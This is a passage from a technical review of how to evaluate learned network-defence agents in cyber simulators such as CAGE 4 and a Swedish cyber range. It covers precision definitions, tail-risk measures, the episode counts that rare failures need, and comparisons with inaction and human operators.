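Rice and colleagues then scored the same actions against accumulated alerts. CAGE 4 reports an alert only on the step when it occurs, so some defenders keep a list of flagged machines. A machine stays on the list until the defender uses Restore or Remove on it. They reconstructed such a list from KEEP's observations and counted an action as correct if its target was on it. By this rule, 71.6% of the Restores and 53.9% of the Removes were correct.

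The figures differ because a flag is weak evidence of an attacker. Users' ordinary work sets off false alerts, and a flag can remain after an attacker has left. In a related test, where a scripted supervisor worked alongside KEEP, an average of 38% of machines were flagged at each step. The attacker held 28.5% of the flagged machines, compared with 20.8% of all the machines the defender could act on. Nearly half of the compromised machines were not flagged.

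Subtracting one precision from the other gives a minimum for the harm done by stale or false alerts. If 71.6% of Restores hit flagged machines and only 45.6% hit compromised ones, then at least 26%, or about 20 per episode, hit machines that were flagged but clean. Another 28.4%, or about 22 per episode, hit machines with no outstanding alert. These are estimates because the reconstructed list sometimes treated the echo of KEEP's own last action as an alert, so it may be too long.

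The true-state figure measures how often the defender used Restore on a machine where an attacker was present, which an organisation needs to know to estimate costs. The alert figure measures how often the defender had a recorded reason to act. In a review after an incident, it helps reviewers distinguish a defender that followed a false alert from one that wiped a machine without any alert. The alert figure is a poor measure of success, though, because a defender that neglects flagged machines builds up a longer list of them, and more of its later Restores then count as correct.

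A published precision is therefore hard to interpret without its definition. Rice and colleagues point to a 2026 paper on ACDZero, a defender that plans by searching possible future moves. The paper reports 71% precision for ACDZero and 61% for KEEP but does not define a correct action. The 61% does not match either figure for KEEP's Restores, or the 33.3% KEEP gets when Restores and Removes are pooled and scored against the true state. A reader cannot tell from these numbers which defender recovers machines more accurately.

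Precision can also rise while the score falls. The researchers gave KEEP a supervisor that read the true state and ordered a Restore wherever it found an attacker. Precision rose to 65.2%, but the score fell by 333 points per episode. The supervisor issued about 402 orders per episode, most of them to agents that were still busy. The team carried out only about 74 of these orders but lost a point for every one issued. When the supervisor waited for agents to become free, the team carried out exactly the same actions, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from KEEP's.

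### The moment of comparison

Results also depend on when the evaluator reads the true state. Rice and colleagues first read it after each Restore had finished. By then, every successful Restore had already cleaned its machine, so the action looked unnecessary, and KEEP's precision came out below 1%. They corrected this by reading the state one step before the Restore completed.

That moment is still three steps after the defender's decision. If an attacker arrives in between, a Restore that was unjustified when the defender chose it counts as correct. This is reasonable for measuring what the action achieved, but judging the decision itself requires the state at the step when the defender made it.

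A simulator can also miss a compromise if it records compromised machines only at the end of each step. Bates and colleagues point out that an attacker may take over a machine and lose it again within a single step. They therefore count compromised machines both during and at the end of each step and keep the higher number. If the attacker holds three machines midway through and two at the end, the count for that step is three.

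### Whether a milder action would have worked

In the invented table, 25 of the 50 correct Restores were on machines where the attacker had only user rights. Remove would have been enough on those machines, but precision counts all 50 Restores as successes. A separate measure of proportion gives the share of correct Restores for which no milder action would have driven out the attacker, which is 50% here.

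Claypoole and colleagues collected the data for such a measure from two CAGE 2 entries, Cardiffuni, which won, and Mindrake, which came third. The competition's evaluation script saved the actions and the total reward but not the state of the machines, so the researchers changed it to record the true state of 12 machines before every defensive action. They then matched each action with its target's state before and after the step. The effect of each action was clear unless the attacker and defender acted on the same machine in the same step, in which case either could have caused the change. Each defender played 1,000 episodes in each of the nine combinations of three attackers and three episode lengths.

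About 65% to 70% of Restores were used on machines where the attacker had only user rights. Remove would have cleared these machines without the one-point penalty, so at most 35% of the Restores were both correct and necessary.

About 56% of Cardiffuni's actions were Removes. Removes that hit an attacker with user rights made up 0.26% of its actions, so only about one Remove in 200 had anything to remove. For Mindrake, such Removes made up 0.12% of all actions. The 0.26% and 0.12% figures exclude the episodes with the inactive attacker.

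Recordings of individual episodes suggest why this happened. When the attacker broke into a machine in the enterprise subnet, the defender typically restored it at once. When there was no break-in to respond to, Cardiffuni usually chose Remove and Mindrake usually placed a decoy.

These figures rely on full knowledge of the true state. A defender that cannot tell whether an attacker has user rights or full control has good reason to choose Restore, since Remove might fail and give the attacker another turn. Claypoole and colleagues did not measure how often the two defenders could tell the difference. A fair review would check whether a milder action would have worked and, separately, whether the defender could have known this from its observations. The first check is harder on real machines, where an intruder may have left files that restart the malicious program after a defender ends it.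 Remove is therefore likely to work less often on a real network than in CAGE 2.

Decoys and traffic blocks need different counts, because a defender often uses them where there is no attacker yet. For decoys, the evaluator can count the attacks they absorb. In the CAGE 2 episodes, decoys stopped up to 94% of the exploits that would have directly given the attacker full control. For a traffic block, it is useful to count both the attempted intrusions and the legitimate connections it stopped.

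### Weighting errors by machine

All the rates so far weight every machine equally. Suppose two defenders each carry out 20 Restores. The first is wrong ten times, always on laptops, where a needless Restore costs 150 euros, so its precision is 50% and its errors cost 1,500 euros. The second is wrong once, on the wholesaler's order server, where a needless Restore costs 17,000 euros. Its precision is 95%, but its error costs more than eleven times as much as the first defender's ten combined.

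An evaluator can avoid this distortion by adding up the harm from each wrong action instead of counting the actions. A missed compromise counts as attack damage, calculated as the intruder's hourly damage on that machine multiplied by the hours until recovery.

Some simulators already give different errors different weights. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a training environment whose ransomware scenario awards 5 points for isolating a compromised machine and deducts 2 for isolating a clean one. With these weights, isolating a machine gains points on average when the chance that it is compromised exceeds 2/7 (about 29%), and this threshold is the same for every machine.

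Scenarios with industrial equipment add a penalty of 10,000 points if the attacker physically destroys a controller, so that no number of recoveries on office machines can hide the loss. This penalty covers only damage by the attacker. A separate one would be needed for a defender that stops a controller by mistake.

Jankowski reports service uptime, the number of isolated machines and the time to containment alongside the reward. These figures let an evaluator recognise a defender that keeps the attacker out by cutting off most of the network.

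### Estimating the true state on a live network

On a live network, nobody has a complete list of compromised machines. Alerts are always available, but scoring actions by them can greatly overstate an agent's precision. Doing so raised the measured precision of KEEP's Restores by 26 points.

A better source is the copy of disk and memory that responders should make before they wipe a machine. An investigator can examine the copies later and label each machine compromised, clean or unresolved. Suppose a defender has restored 40 machines, and the investigator finds 18 compromised, 12 clean and 10 unresolved. Precision then lies between 18 ÷ 40 and 28 ÷ 40, or 45% and 70%. Leaving out the unresolved machines would give 60%, but that assumes they resemble the rest, and they may well differ because a skilled intruder leaves fewer traces.

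Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the machines that the defender left alone. The team can examine a random sample of those machines. If it checks 100 out of 2,000 and finds two compromised, the best estimate is 40 missed machines, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 140. If the defender correctly restored 30 machines, recall could be from about 18% to 86%. Narrowing this range requires a larger sample, which takes investigators more time.

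The defender's own actions can also cut off the evidence needed to judge them. In the cyber range built by Nyberg and colleagues, the first version of the isolation action blocked all traffic between a machine and the other subnets, including alerts from the machine's monitoring program, so the defender could no longer observe what happened on it. An isolated machine needs to keep a connection to the monitoring system, or nobody will be able to tell later whether isolating it was right.

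A team can also stage an attack itself, so that it knows which machines it has entered, but someone still has to translate the attack tool's log into the states the evaluation uses. Nyberg and colleagues ran their own automated attacker but did not estimate false-negative rates, because they had not mapped the attacker's actions to the attack steps in their model.

After a real intrusion, software may help to work out what the intruder did. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) presents a system that infers an attack from a description of the network and the alerts it produced. The researchers tested it on known attacks, with 20 predictions for each scenario, and counted the attack actions it identified correctly, those it wrongly added and those it missed. These counts give the reconstruction's precision and recall. A team needs both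 before it uses the reconstruction to judge a defender, because a correct Restore will look like a mistake if the reconstruction missed the compromised machine.

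## Reading a total score and its worst cases

Competitions and papers usually rank defenders by their average return over a set of test episodes. In CAGE 4, that single number combines users' failed work and failed connections, the attacker's disruptions, and the points deducted for Restores.

### Taking the average apart

An average return is the sum of the averages of its parts, so the total doesn't show how much each part contributed. A defender that loses an average of 40 points per episode through Restores and 60 through users' failed work scores −100, as does one that loses 10 through Restores and 90 through failed work. An organisation would want to know which of these defenders it was getting.

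Rice and colleagues broke down the scores of KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two CAGE 4 defenders whose developers released both code and trained policies. They first checked whether they could reproduce the published scores. Over four runs of 100 episodes each, KEEP averaged −191.34 (published −193.68) and H-MARL Expert −131.34 (published −129.53). Each new score's 95% interval is about 20 points wide and contains the published score.

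They then ran both defenders on the same 100 scenarios and counted the Restores. Each Restore loses one point, so the count equals the points lost to Restores. They repeated the test with Wrecker, an attacker they had designed to focus on disruption.

| Defender | Attacker | Score | Lost through the Restore charge | Lost through everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | Standard | −187.3 | 77.5 | 109.9 |
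| H-MARL Expert | Standard | −136.4 | 37.2 | 99.2 |
| KEEP | Wrecker | −1,115.7 | 74.0 | 1,041.7 |
| H-MARL Expert | Wrecker | −842.8 | 40.9 | 801.9 |

Against the standard attacker, the charge makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's. H-MARL Expert leads by 50.9 points, and 40.3 of those come from ordering fewer Restores. The other 10.6 points come from the rest of the score and may be due to chance.

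An evaluator who knows how much harm a Restore does can replace the one-point penalty with one that reflects it. If the penalty were five points and both defenders behaved as before, KEEP would score about −497 and H-MARL Expert about −285, a gap of 212 points. With no penalty, H-MARL Expert would still lead, but by only 10.6 points. The size of its lead depends mostly on the Restore penalty.

The last column is harder to divide because TTCP's rules deduct the same points for a user's failed work whether the attacker has degraded the machine or a defender is restoring it. The figure therefore combines harm from the attack and from the defence. To separate them, an evaluator would need a log that records the cause of each penalty, but the competition's own log omits even the reward at each step.

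### Orders that never ran

The penalty also applies to Restore orders that the simulator discards because the defender is busy. The simulator gives no error message, and the observations that TTCP documents for competitors do not show whether a defender is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid this penalty because their developers added code that checks the simulator for whether a defender is busy and, if so, holds back new orders.

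When Rice and colleagues switched that code off, H-MARL Expert's score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, although its team carried out exactly the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. The whole difference came from penalties for 146 discarded Restore orders per episode. KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −286.90, again because of these penalties. Without the code, the two defenders would be 4.5 points apart instead of 51. A competitor who relied on the documented observations could therefore lose a hundred points or more per episode for orders that were never carried out.

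CAGE 2 did not have this fault, because every action finished in one step, but it had others. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine, and that the defender's observations sometimes missed an attack altogether.

### Chance, retraining and the attacker

KEEP's policy assigns a probability to each action, and the evaluation program uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The official script fixes the random numbers used to generate the scenario but not those used to pick the defender's actions, so the same command gives a different score each time.

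To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues ran each of the 100 scenarios four times with different draws. Scores within one scenario had a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while the scenarios themselves differed by a standard deviation of only 21.03. Variances are the squares of these numbers and can be added, so the share that comes from the draws is

59.39² ÷ (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

The 95% interval runs from 71.6% to 99.8%. This share includes the reactions of the attacker and the users, who act differently when the defender does.

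Together the two variances give a standard deviation of 63 points per episode, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 6.3. Two runs of the unchanged KEEP policy differed by as much as 14.9 points. The top two entries in the competition were 4.65 points apart. If their scores are as noisy as KEEP's, distinguishing a gap of that size from chance would take about 1,400 episodes of each entry.

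An evaluator could remove the randomness by making KEEP always take its most probable action, but this nearly triples its loss, giving a score of −552.22, so its random choices are evidently part of how it defends.

Scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times, after repairing two faults in the released training program. The three defenders averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. An organisation that repeats the training of a published defender may therefore get a much worse one.

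The choice of attacker had an even larger effect. Both defenders lost about six times as much against Wrecker as against the standard attacker. Once the standard attacker has full control of a machine but has not finished exploring the surrounding subnet, it explores half the time and otherwise disrupts services or degrades users' work. In the same situation, Wrecker explores 5% of the time and otherwise does damage. It also takes control faster and keeps returning to machines it already holds. Against eight other scripted attackers, KEEP scored between −98.52 and −205.66.

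### Which rankings hold

H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP is still credible after the audit. It is much larger than the sampling noise, and it grows to 273 points against Wrecker, where the Restore charge explains only 33 of them. The order of first and second place in the competition is uncertain, unless the leading entries' scores were far less noisy than KEEP's.

Other published comparisons don't give enough information to show which agent is better. ACDZero's reported lead over KEEP is 43.7 points, too large to be sampling noise alone. But its developers didn't publish Restore counts, and KEEP loses 77 points to Restores, so ACDZero could have gained its whole lead by restoring less often. HC-MARL, a newer design with several layers of control, scored −131.6, which its developers compared with −181.62 for H-MARL. That was the score of the weaker H-MARL Meta, and H-MARL Expert's published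 score of −129.53 is slightly better than HC-MARL's. HC-MARL also used seven defenders in a scenario designed for five.

Rice and colleagues withdrew their conclusion that H-MARL Expert was harder to direct than KEEP. They had based it on a test in which a scripted supervisor ordered Restores during Wrecker's attacks. The supervisor recovered 48.7% of the loss that Wrecker added for KEEP but only 14.0% for H-MARL Expert. H-MARL Expert's agents were busy more often, and only 35.8% of the supervisor's orders to them ran. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, it recovered 67.3% for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL Expert, and the margins of error overlapped.

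Of the five published comparison tables that Rice and colleagues examined, none contained enough detail to make its scores comparable. They ask anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score to disclose:

1. the exact trained policy and code version, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy
2. how the policy picked its actions, the random seeds, the number of episodes, and what any reported spread measures
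3. what the evaluator scored, by what rule and on which scenario, including the definition of a correct action behind any precision figure
4. which attacker the defender faced
5. whether action counts refer to orders given or actions carried out, how many Restores there were of each, and whether every agent's orders were subject to the charge.

The fifth item is specific to simulators whose actions take several steps. The others would apply to almost any test of a learned defender.

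### Compromises that vanish within a step

Even a fully documented score can miss part of an attack. In the usual setting of Yawning Titan and CAGE 2, the attacker moves first in each step, then the defender, and the simulator calculates the reward last, so the defender gets no penalty for a machine that is compromised and restored in the same step. Bates and colleagues instead use the count described earlier. They count the compromised machines during each step and again at its end, and score the step by the higher number, so lower scores are better.

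Bates and colleagues used this measure to compare defenders trained on different rewards. A sparse reward gives points in only a few situations, such as when the whole network is clean. A dense reward, such as the standard CAGE formula, adds or deducts points for many conditions and actions. For each reward in each setting, they trained 25 defenders from different random starts and tested each one for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The settings included the CAGE 2 network and chains of 2 to 50 machines in Yawning Titan, where the attacker strikes on 90% of steps.

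The best reward on the chains was sparse, giving 1 point for a clean network and deducting 1 when the attacker held every machine. Defenders trained on it and allowed to place decoys had an average of 2.0 machines compromised per step across all chain lengths and orders of play. A dense reward with a penalty for each action resulted in 6.2. Another sparse reward, which only deducted a point for total compromise, did worse than the dense one at 10.3, probably because defenders encounter total compromise less often as they improve and so have little left to learn from.

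The chains also show how far the ordinary return can mislead. When the attacker moved first, defenders rewarded only for a clean network earned 100 points out of 100, even though the attacker seized a machine on nine steps out of ten and lost it before the step ended. Those seizures gave the defenders a score of 0.9 on the new measure, which Bates and colleagues calculate is the best possible result in this setting. The defenders used Restore on all 100 steps, and the reward gave them no reason to stop, although nobody on a working network could use a machine that is always being restored.

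On the CAGE 2 network the results were less one-sided.

| Reward used in training | Compromised machines per step | The same, worst 5% of cases | Restores per episode | Disruptions of the operational server per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for a clean network | 1.29 | 3.11 | 66.3 | 0.28 |
| +1 for a clean network, −1 for a disruption of the operational server | 1.35 | 2.93 | 75.2 | 2.56 |
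| −1 for a disruption of the operational server | 2.77 | 3.64 | 28.6 | 4.93 |
| Standard CAGE 2 formula | 1.41 | 2.02 | 85.6 | 0.03 |

Defenders trained only to keep the network clean used Restore 22% less than the standard defenders. Per episode, they restored user machines about 63 times and servers about 3 times, compared with 16 and 69 times for the standard defenders. At the invented costs used earlier, 150 euros for a laptop and 17,000 for a server, their restores cost about 67,000 euros per episode, and the standard defenders' cost about 1.18 million. Each extra disruption of the operational server would have to cost roughly 4.5 million euros to cancel that saving. A disruption could cost that much in a large plant, but is unlikely to at the wholesaler.

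When Bates and colleagues scored the same defenders with the standard formula, those trained for a clean network had a better median score per step than the others (−0.97 against −1.09) but a worse mean (−1.37 against −0.99). They usually did better, but their worst cases lowered the mean. In this minority of cases, the attacker reached the operational server, where each disruption loses 10 points.

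### Equal averages, unequal disasters

The "worst 5%" figures are values of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst given fraction of cases. For 100 episodes with their costs sorted from lowest to highest, the CVaR at 10% is the mean of the last ten:

CVaR = (C₉₁ + C₉₂ + … + C₁₀₀) ÷ 10

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used this formula in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* to test simulated robots that had to move around hazards. The training methods aimed to keep the average cost of an episode within a budget of 25. One method averaged 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Across all the methods and tasks in this test, the worst tenth averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Heavier penalties did not help in the most hazardous surroundings. The robots more or less stopped doing their task, and the worst episodes still exceeded five times the budget. In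 other tasks, where safe and successful episodes were common, similar methods brought the worst cases under control. For network defenders, this suggests that raising the penalty for an outage may not be enough to prevent rare, large outages.

Suppose the wholesaler is choosing between two defenders. The steady one costs 8,000 euros in half of its episodes and 12,000 in the other half. The risky one costs 5,000 euros in 999 episodes out of 1,000. In the remaining episode, it wipes a shared database and stops all orders for almost a month, which costs 5,005,000 euros.

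| Cost per episode, in euros | Steady defender | Risky defender |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 12,000 | 105,000 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 12,000 | 505,000 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 12,000 | 5,005,000 |

The means are equal, but a company that could not survive a month without orders should choose the steady defender. The CVaR also depends on the fraction of episodes it averages. At 5%, it averages one disaster with 49 ordinary episodes, so the result is only about 2% of the loss from the outage. An evaluator should therefore report the largest single loss next to the CVaR.

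These figures assume that the wholesaler knows how often the outage happens. In a test of 100 episodes, there is a 90% chance that it never happens. The risky defender's mean and CVaR would then both be 5,000 euros, and it would look twice as good as the steady one.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, also note that fewer observations contribute to the estimate as the fraction becomes more extreme. They fit a statistical curve to the losses above a threshold and extend it to more extreme losses. In a simulated financial problem, policies trained this way lost less in extreme markets. The method suits losses that increase gradually. It would not help the wholesaler, because a record of 5,000-euro episodes contains no evidence of a 5-million-euro outage.

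### How many episodes a rare failure needs

If a failure occurs in one episode out of 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent episodes is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last column of the table shows how high the true failure rate could be if the test produced no failures.

| Episodes | Chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure | Upper 95% limit on the rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.0% |
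| 693 | 50% | 0.43% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 95% | 0.10% |
| 4,603 | 99% | 0.065% |

If an agent does no damage in n test runs, the 95% upper limit on its damage rate, p, is about 3 ÷ n. This "rule of three" comes from setting the chance of a clean test, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate networks, plans its tests with this rule, which requires a few hundred runs in each condition to support a claim that an agent does damage in under 1% of runs. A CAGE 4 evaluation has 100 episodes, too few to support even that claim.

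Seeing a failure once is not enough to measure its rate. If a failure occurs in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, an evaluator needs 10,000 episodes to see about ten examples, and a count of ten would still be compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000.

A clean test also does little to distinguish one low failure rate from another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how far such a result should shift an evaluator's beliefs. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks that failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 are equally likely. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 38%.

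A low limit on the rate also doesn't mean a low limit on the cost. After 3,000 clean episodes, the wholesaler's outage could still occur in one episode in 1,000. At 5 million euros per outage, that averages 5,000 euros per episode, as much as the risky defender costs on an ordinary day.

All of these numbers are valid only if the episodes are independent. The evaluation script released with KEEP does not produce independent episodes when it runs on several processors at once. Rice and colleagues found that with 12 processes it generates at most 12 different scenarios and repeats each one eight or nine times. They know of no published score that came from this mode, but an evaluator who used it would have far less evidence than 100 independent episodes would provide.

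The episodes must also come from the defender that the organisation will install, because clean results from other policies trained with the same reward are weak evidence about it. The design by Bates and colleagues gives 25,000 episodes for each reward in each setting, but spreads them over 25 policies. On the 50-machine chain with a random order of moves, the defenders trained only for a clean network averaged 27 compromised machines, while the best of them averaged 0.94.

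The attackers and networks in the test need to resemble those the defender will meet in service. Wrecker's effect on the CAGE 4 scores shows how much the scores can change when they do not. Even the zero may be unreliable. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0%, without the number of trials or a rounding rule, does not establish that there were no failures. For example, four failures in 1,000 episodes become 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

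Kaur shows that a test designed to provoke a rare mistake needs far fewer episodes than waiting for the mistake in ordinary ones. The wholesaler could start every episode with a false alert on the shared database during the busiest hour of the day. Suppose a faulty defender would then wipe the database nine times out of ten, and a sound one would do so one time in ten. A single run without a wipe would cut the odds that the defender is faulty rather than sound by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that it takes about 4,400 ordinary runs to learn as much when the choice is between failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. The provoked test covers only the situation that somebody thought to stage, and the wholesaler would still have to use its own alert records to estimate how often that situation arises.

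## Comparing a defender with inaction and with human operators

A defender that can cause outages may do more harm than the intruder. Evaluators can only find this out by running the same attack with nobody responding, and the defender's score means little without that baseline. They should also test a simple rule, such as acting on every alert, to learn whether training has added anything. A test with human operators shows whether the defender improves on the people who do the job now. These comparisons are most informative on machines that run real software and do work for users, because a simulated shutdown interrupts only what the simulator's designers included.

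### Two hours under attack

Nyberg and colleagues ran all these comparisons in Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range (a network of virtual machines for security exercises). Their network has 37 machines and handles maintenance records, spare-parts orders and salaries. Simulated employees exchange emails, open files and use internal web pages. A simulated administrator sometimes connects to machines and runs commands, which can look much like an intrusion.

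An automated tool called Lore attacked for two hours per episode, about as long as it takes to reach its goals unopposed. The "guided" version ignores any machine that is not on the fastest route to the payroll server. The "exploratory" version picks targets more randomly and has more actions available. Both start on a machine that the defender can neither observe nor control.

Every 30 seconds, the defender received any new alerts and could either shut down a machine or block traffic between it and other subnets. It had no command to reverse either action.

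The penalties were based on ratings of 1 to 5 for each machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each 30-second step, the penalty for a machine under the attacker's control is the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. The penalty for a machine that the defender has shut down is its availability rating, and the penalty for a blocked machine is half its availability rating. An employee's computer has ratings of 2, 5 and 5, so the penalty per step is 7 points when the attacker controls it, 5 when it is shut down and 2.5 when it is blocked. Shutting one down for the full two hours adds 1,200 points.

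On these figures, shutting down an employee's computer to prevent its capture is worthwhile only if the chance of capture is above 5/7, or 71%. The file server has ratings of 2, 2 and 4, so shutting it down does as much harm as losing it to the attacker. Shutting it down can be worthwhile only if this also protects other machines.

Nyberg and colleagues tested inaction, a rule that responds to every alert on the affected machine, and two learned defenders. Both learned defenders trained in a simulator for 2 million steps. One trained with perfectly accurate alerts, and the other with noisy alerts, where the simulator raised false alerts at a rate of 1% and missed 1% of the attacker's real steps. The results come from 134 episodes, about 30 for each policy, some with simulated users and some without. Five people experienced in log analysis also did the task, three against the guided attacker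 and two against the exploratory one. The table gives the averages with users present.

| Attacker | Defender | Attack cost | Defence cost | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | Inaction | 2,883 | 0 | −2,883 |
| Guided | People | 2,141 | 815 | −2,956 |
| Guided | Learned, with noise | 1,655 | 4,157 | −5,812 |
| Guided | Rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | −9,525 |
| Guided | Learned, without noise | 1,435 | 11,770 | −13,205 |
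| Exploratory | People | 1,806 | 1,069 | −2,875 |
| Exploratory | Learned, with noise | 3,032 | 5,565 | −8,597 |
| Exploratory | Inaction | 10,875 | 0 | −10,875 |
| Exploratory | Rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | −12,157 |
| Exploratory | Learned, without noise | 1,815 | 12,456 | −14,270 |

Against the guided attacker, every automated defender cut the attack cost by more than 40% but did worse than inaction. The defender trained without noise prevented 1,448 points of attack cost but caused 11,770 points of disruption, equivalent to switching off almost ten employees' computers for the whole two hours.

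The exploratory attacker does far more damage when nobody responds, so there is more to gain from a response. Even so, only the human operators and the noise-trained defender beat inaction. The noise-trained defender's lead of 2,278 points is uncertain. Its returns had a standard deviation of 4,745, and in some episodes it let the attacker into the employees' part of the network. If the episodes were spread evenly, it played only seven or eight in this setting, so the standard error of its mean is about 1,700 points.

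### The price of false alerts

Nyberg and colleagues measured false alerts by running the network with no attacker and no defender. False alerts for each kind of attack step appeared in an average of 1.7% of time steps without users and 3.3% with them. At the higher rate, a two-hour episode would contain about eight false alerts for each kind of attack step that the defender monitors, and the rule would treat them all as attacks.

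Against the guided attacker, adding users roughly doubled the total cost of the rule (from 4,721 to 9,525) and of the defender trained without noise (from 6,307 to 13,205). Most of the increase came from needless disruption, but attack costs also rose, perhaps because the attacker had more time while the defender dealt with false alerts. Against the exploratory attacker, adding users raised the total cost by only about 5% to 15%. That attacker's scanning already set off alerts on employees' computers, including those the attacker could not break into.

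Training with noise probably helped because a single alert no longer proved that an attack was under way. In a simulator without false alerts, it does, so responding immediately tends to earn a higher return. If a given attack step happens in one time step out of 100, the 1% error rates used in training make genuine and false alerts equally common, so one alert means a 50% chance of an attack. With the 3.3% rate measured on the network with users, the chance is 23%. Both are well below the 71% needed to justify shutting down an employee's computer.

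The defenders' behaviour fits this explanation. The noise-trained defender waited 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the rule and 85% for the other learned defender, which also reacted to alerts on neighbouring machines. Training with a false-alert rate closer to 3.3% might have made the defender even more cautious.

All 134 episodes contained an attack, but most two-hour periods on a working network do not. Against the guided attacker, the presence of users raised the noise-trained defender's defence cost by about 2,600 points. If false alerts add about as much when there is no attacker, the defender does about 2,600 points worse than inaction in each quiet period and 2,278 points better in each period with an exploratory attack. By this rough estimate, it would do better than inaction overall only if more than half of all two-hour periods contained such an attack.

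### How much availability counts

Nyberg and colleagues also recalculated the returns with different weights on the two kinds of cost:

R(α) = (1 − α) × Rₐ + α × R_d

Here Rₐ is the part of the return due to the attack and R_d is the part due to the defence. At α = 0 only the attack cost counts, and at α = 1 only the defence cost, which is the loss of availability. The paper's commentary mistakenly swaps these two cases. Inaction has no defence cost, so it is always the best choice at α = 1.

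A defender beats inaction when α is below S ÷ (S + D), where S is the attack cost it averts and D is its defence cost. The published averages with users present give these limits:

| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Learned, with noise | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Rule | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Learned, without noise | 0.11 | 0.42 |

The main results weight both costs equally (α = 0.5). Against the guided attacker, setting α to 0 exactly reverses the ranking, so the defender trained without noise comes first and inaction last. An organisation that cares mostly about secrecy could therefore reasonably choose the defender that looks worst in the main results.

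According to the paper, attack costs would have to be roughly 30% higher before any automated defender beat inaction against the guided attacker. That is about right for the episodes without users, but with users present, attack costs would have to be 3.4 times as high.

Each of the 16 employees' computers has the highest availability rating, the same as the payroll server. Losing one employee's computer would disrupt most organisations less than losing the payroll system. Lowering the computers' ratings would reduce the penalty for shutting them down needlessly, and the automated defenders would score better.

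### What five people can show

Against the guided attacker, the three people had total costs of 2,372, 2,999 and 3,497, so only one did better than inaction. The 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 1,600 to 4,400, so the 73-point difference between their average and inaction is not meaningful. Against the exploratory attacker, the two people had costs of 2,617 and 3,133. The interval is very wide because there are only two results, but its upper end of about 6,150 is still well below the cost of inaction and of every automated defender.

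People did better mainly because they interrupted so little. None of the five had a defence cost above 1,075, which is less than switching off one employee's computer for two hours would add. But they let the guided attacker do more damage than any automated defender did.

The comparison probably favours people in two ways. The participants could search the monitoring system's dashboard, while the automated defenders received alerts that the researchers had translated into a fixed list of attack steps. The researchers designed this translation to miss as little as possible, which meant accepting more false alerts. The participants also protected a single network for two hours, whereas a security analyst on duty has a queue of unrelated alerts.

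### From simulator to working network

The learned defenders had trained entirely in simulation, which may explain part of their poor results. Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between a simulator and a working network into two parts: differences in how machines, users and attackers behave, and the way the designers turn the problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Even a perfect copy of a network will produce a poor defender if it includes what they call "magic" observations, which are facts that no monitoring tool could supply, such as a list of compromised machines. They also warn that a defender trained without simulated users may keep attackers out while badly disrupting normal traffic.

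The Swedish experiment had many such differences. Shutdown and blocking commands sometimes failed because the monitoring system's queues were full, yet the experiment counted them as active as soon as the defender sent them. One kind of attack step, a connection to another subnet, never matched any alert, so the defenders always missed it. At first, simulated users could undo the defender's shutdowns by switching machines back on. Nyberg and colleagues removed this ability, but real employees would still have it.

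Comparing defenders with inaction also helped the researchers check the experiment. For several rounds, a fault prevented Lore from attacking properly. Only the rule and the learned defenders were running at the time, so the researchers mistook the attacker's failure for good defence. They found the fault when they compared the results with inaction, and from then on they began each day with an undefended attack.

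Working networks also change size. Dudman and Bull (2025) explain in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* that most learned defenders must be rebuilt and retrained when a machine is added, because an ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs that depends on the number of machines. Their defender instead chooses among five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and separate code then picks the machine from the alerts. In CAGE 4, it defended as well as ordinary learned defenders and used its actions more efficiently. The choice of machine still depends on the alerts, so a false alert can trigger a Restore on a healthy machine.

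Nyberg and colleagues' defenders can also handle networks of different sizes without retraining. Randomly removing some of three specific machines before an episode made no significant difference to their returns. This is a mild test because the guided attacker never targets those machines.

Another option is to train on real software from the start. Du and Kiekintveld (2026) did this in *FOE-Dreamer*, using a network of eight virtual machines with simulated users. Their defender could isolate or reboot a machine, monitor it more closely, set up a decoy, or wait. It learned a model of the network's behaviour and trained mostly inside that model. After three days of training, its average return was −48 against a cautious attacker and −38 against an opportunistic one. Against the same attackers, a fixed rule scored −138 and −88, random actions −152 and −242, and inaction −178 and −285.

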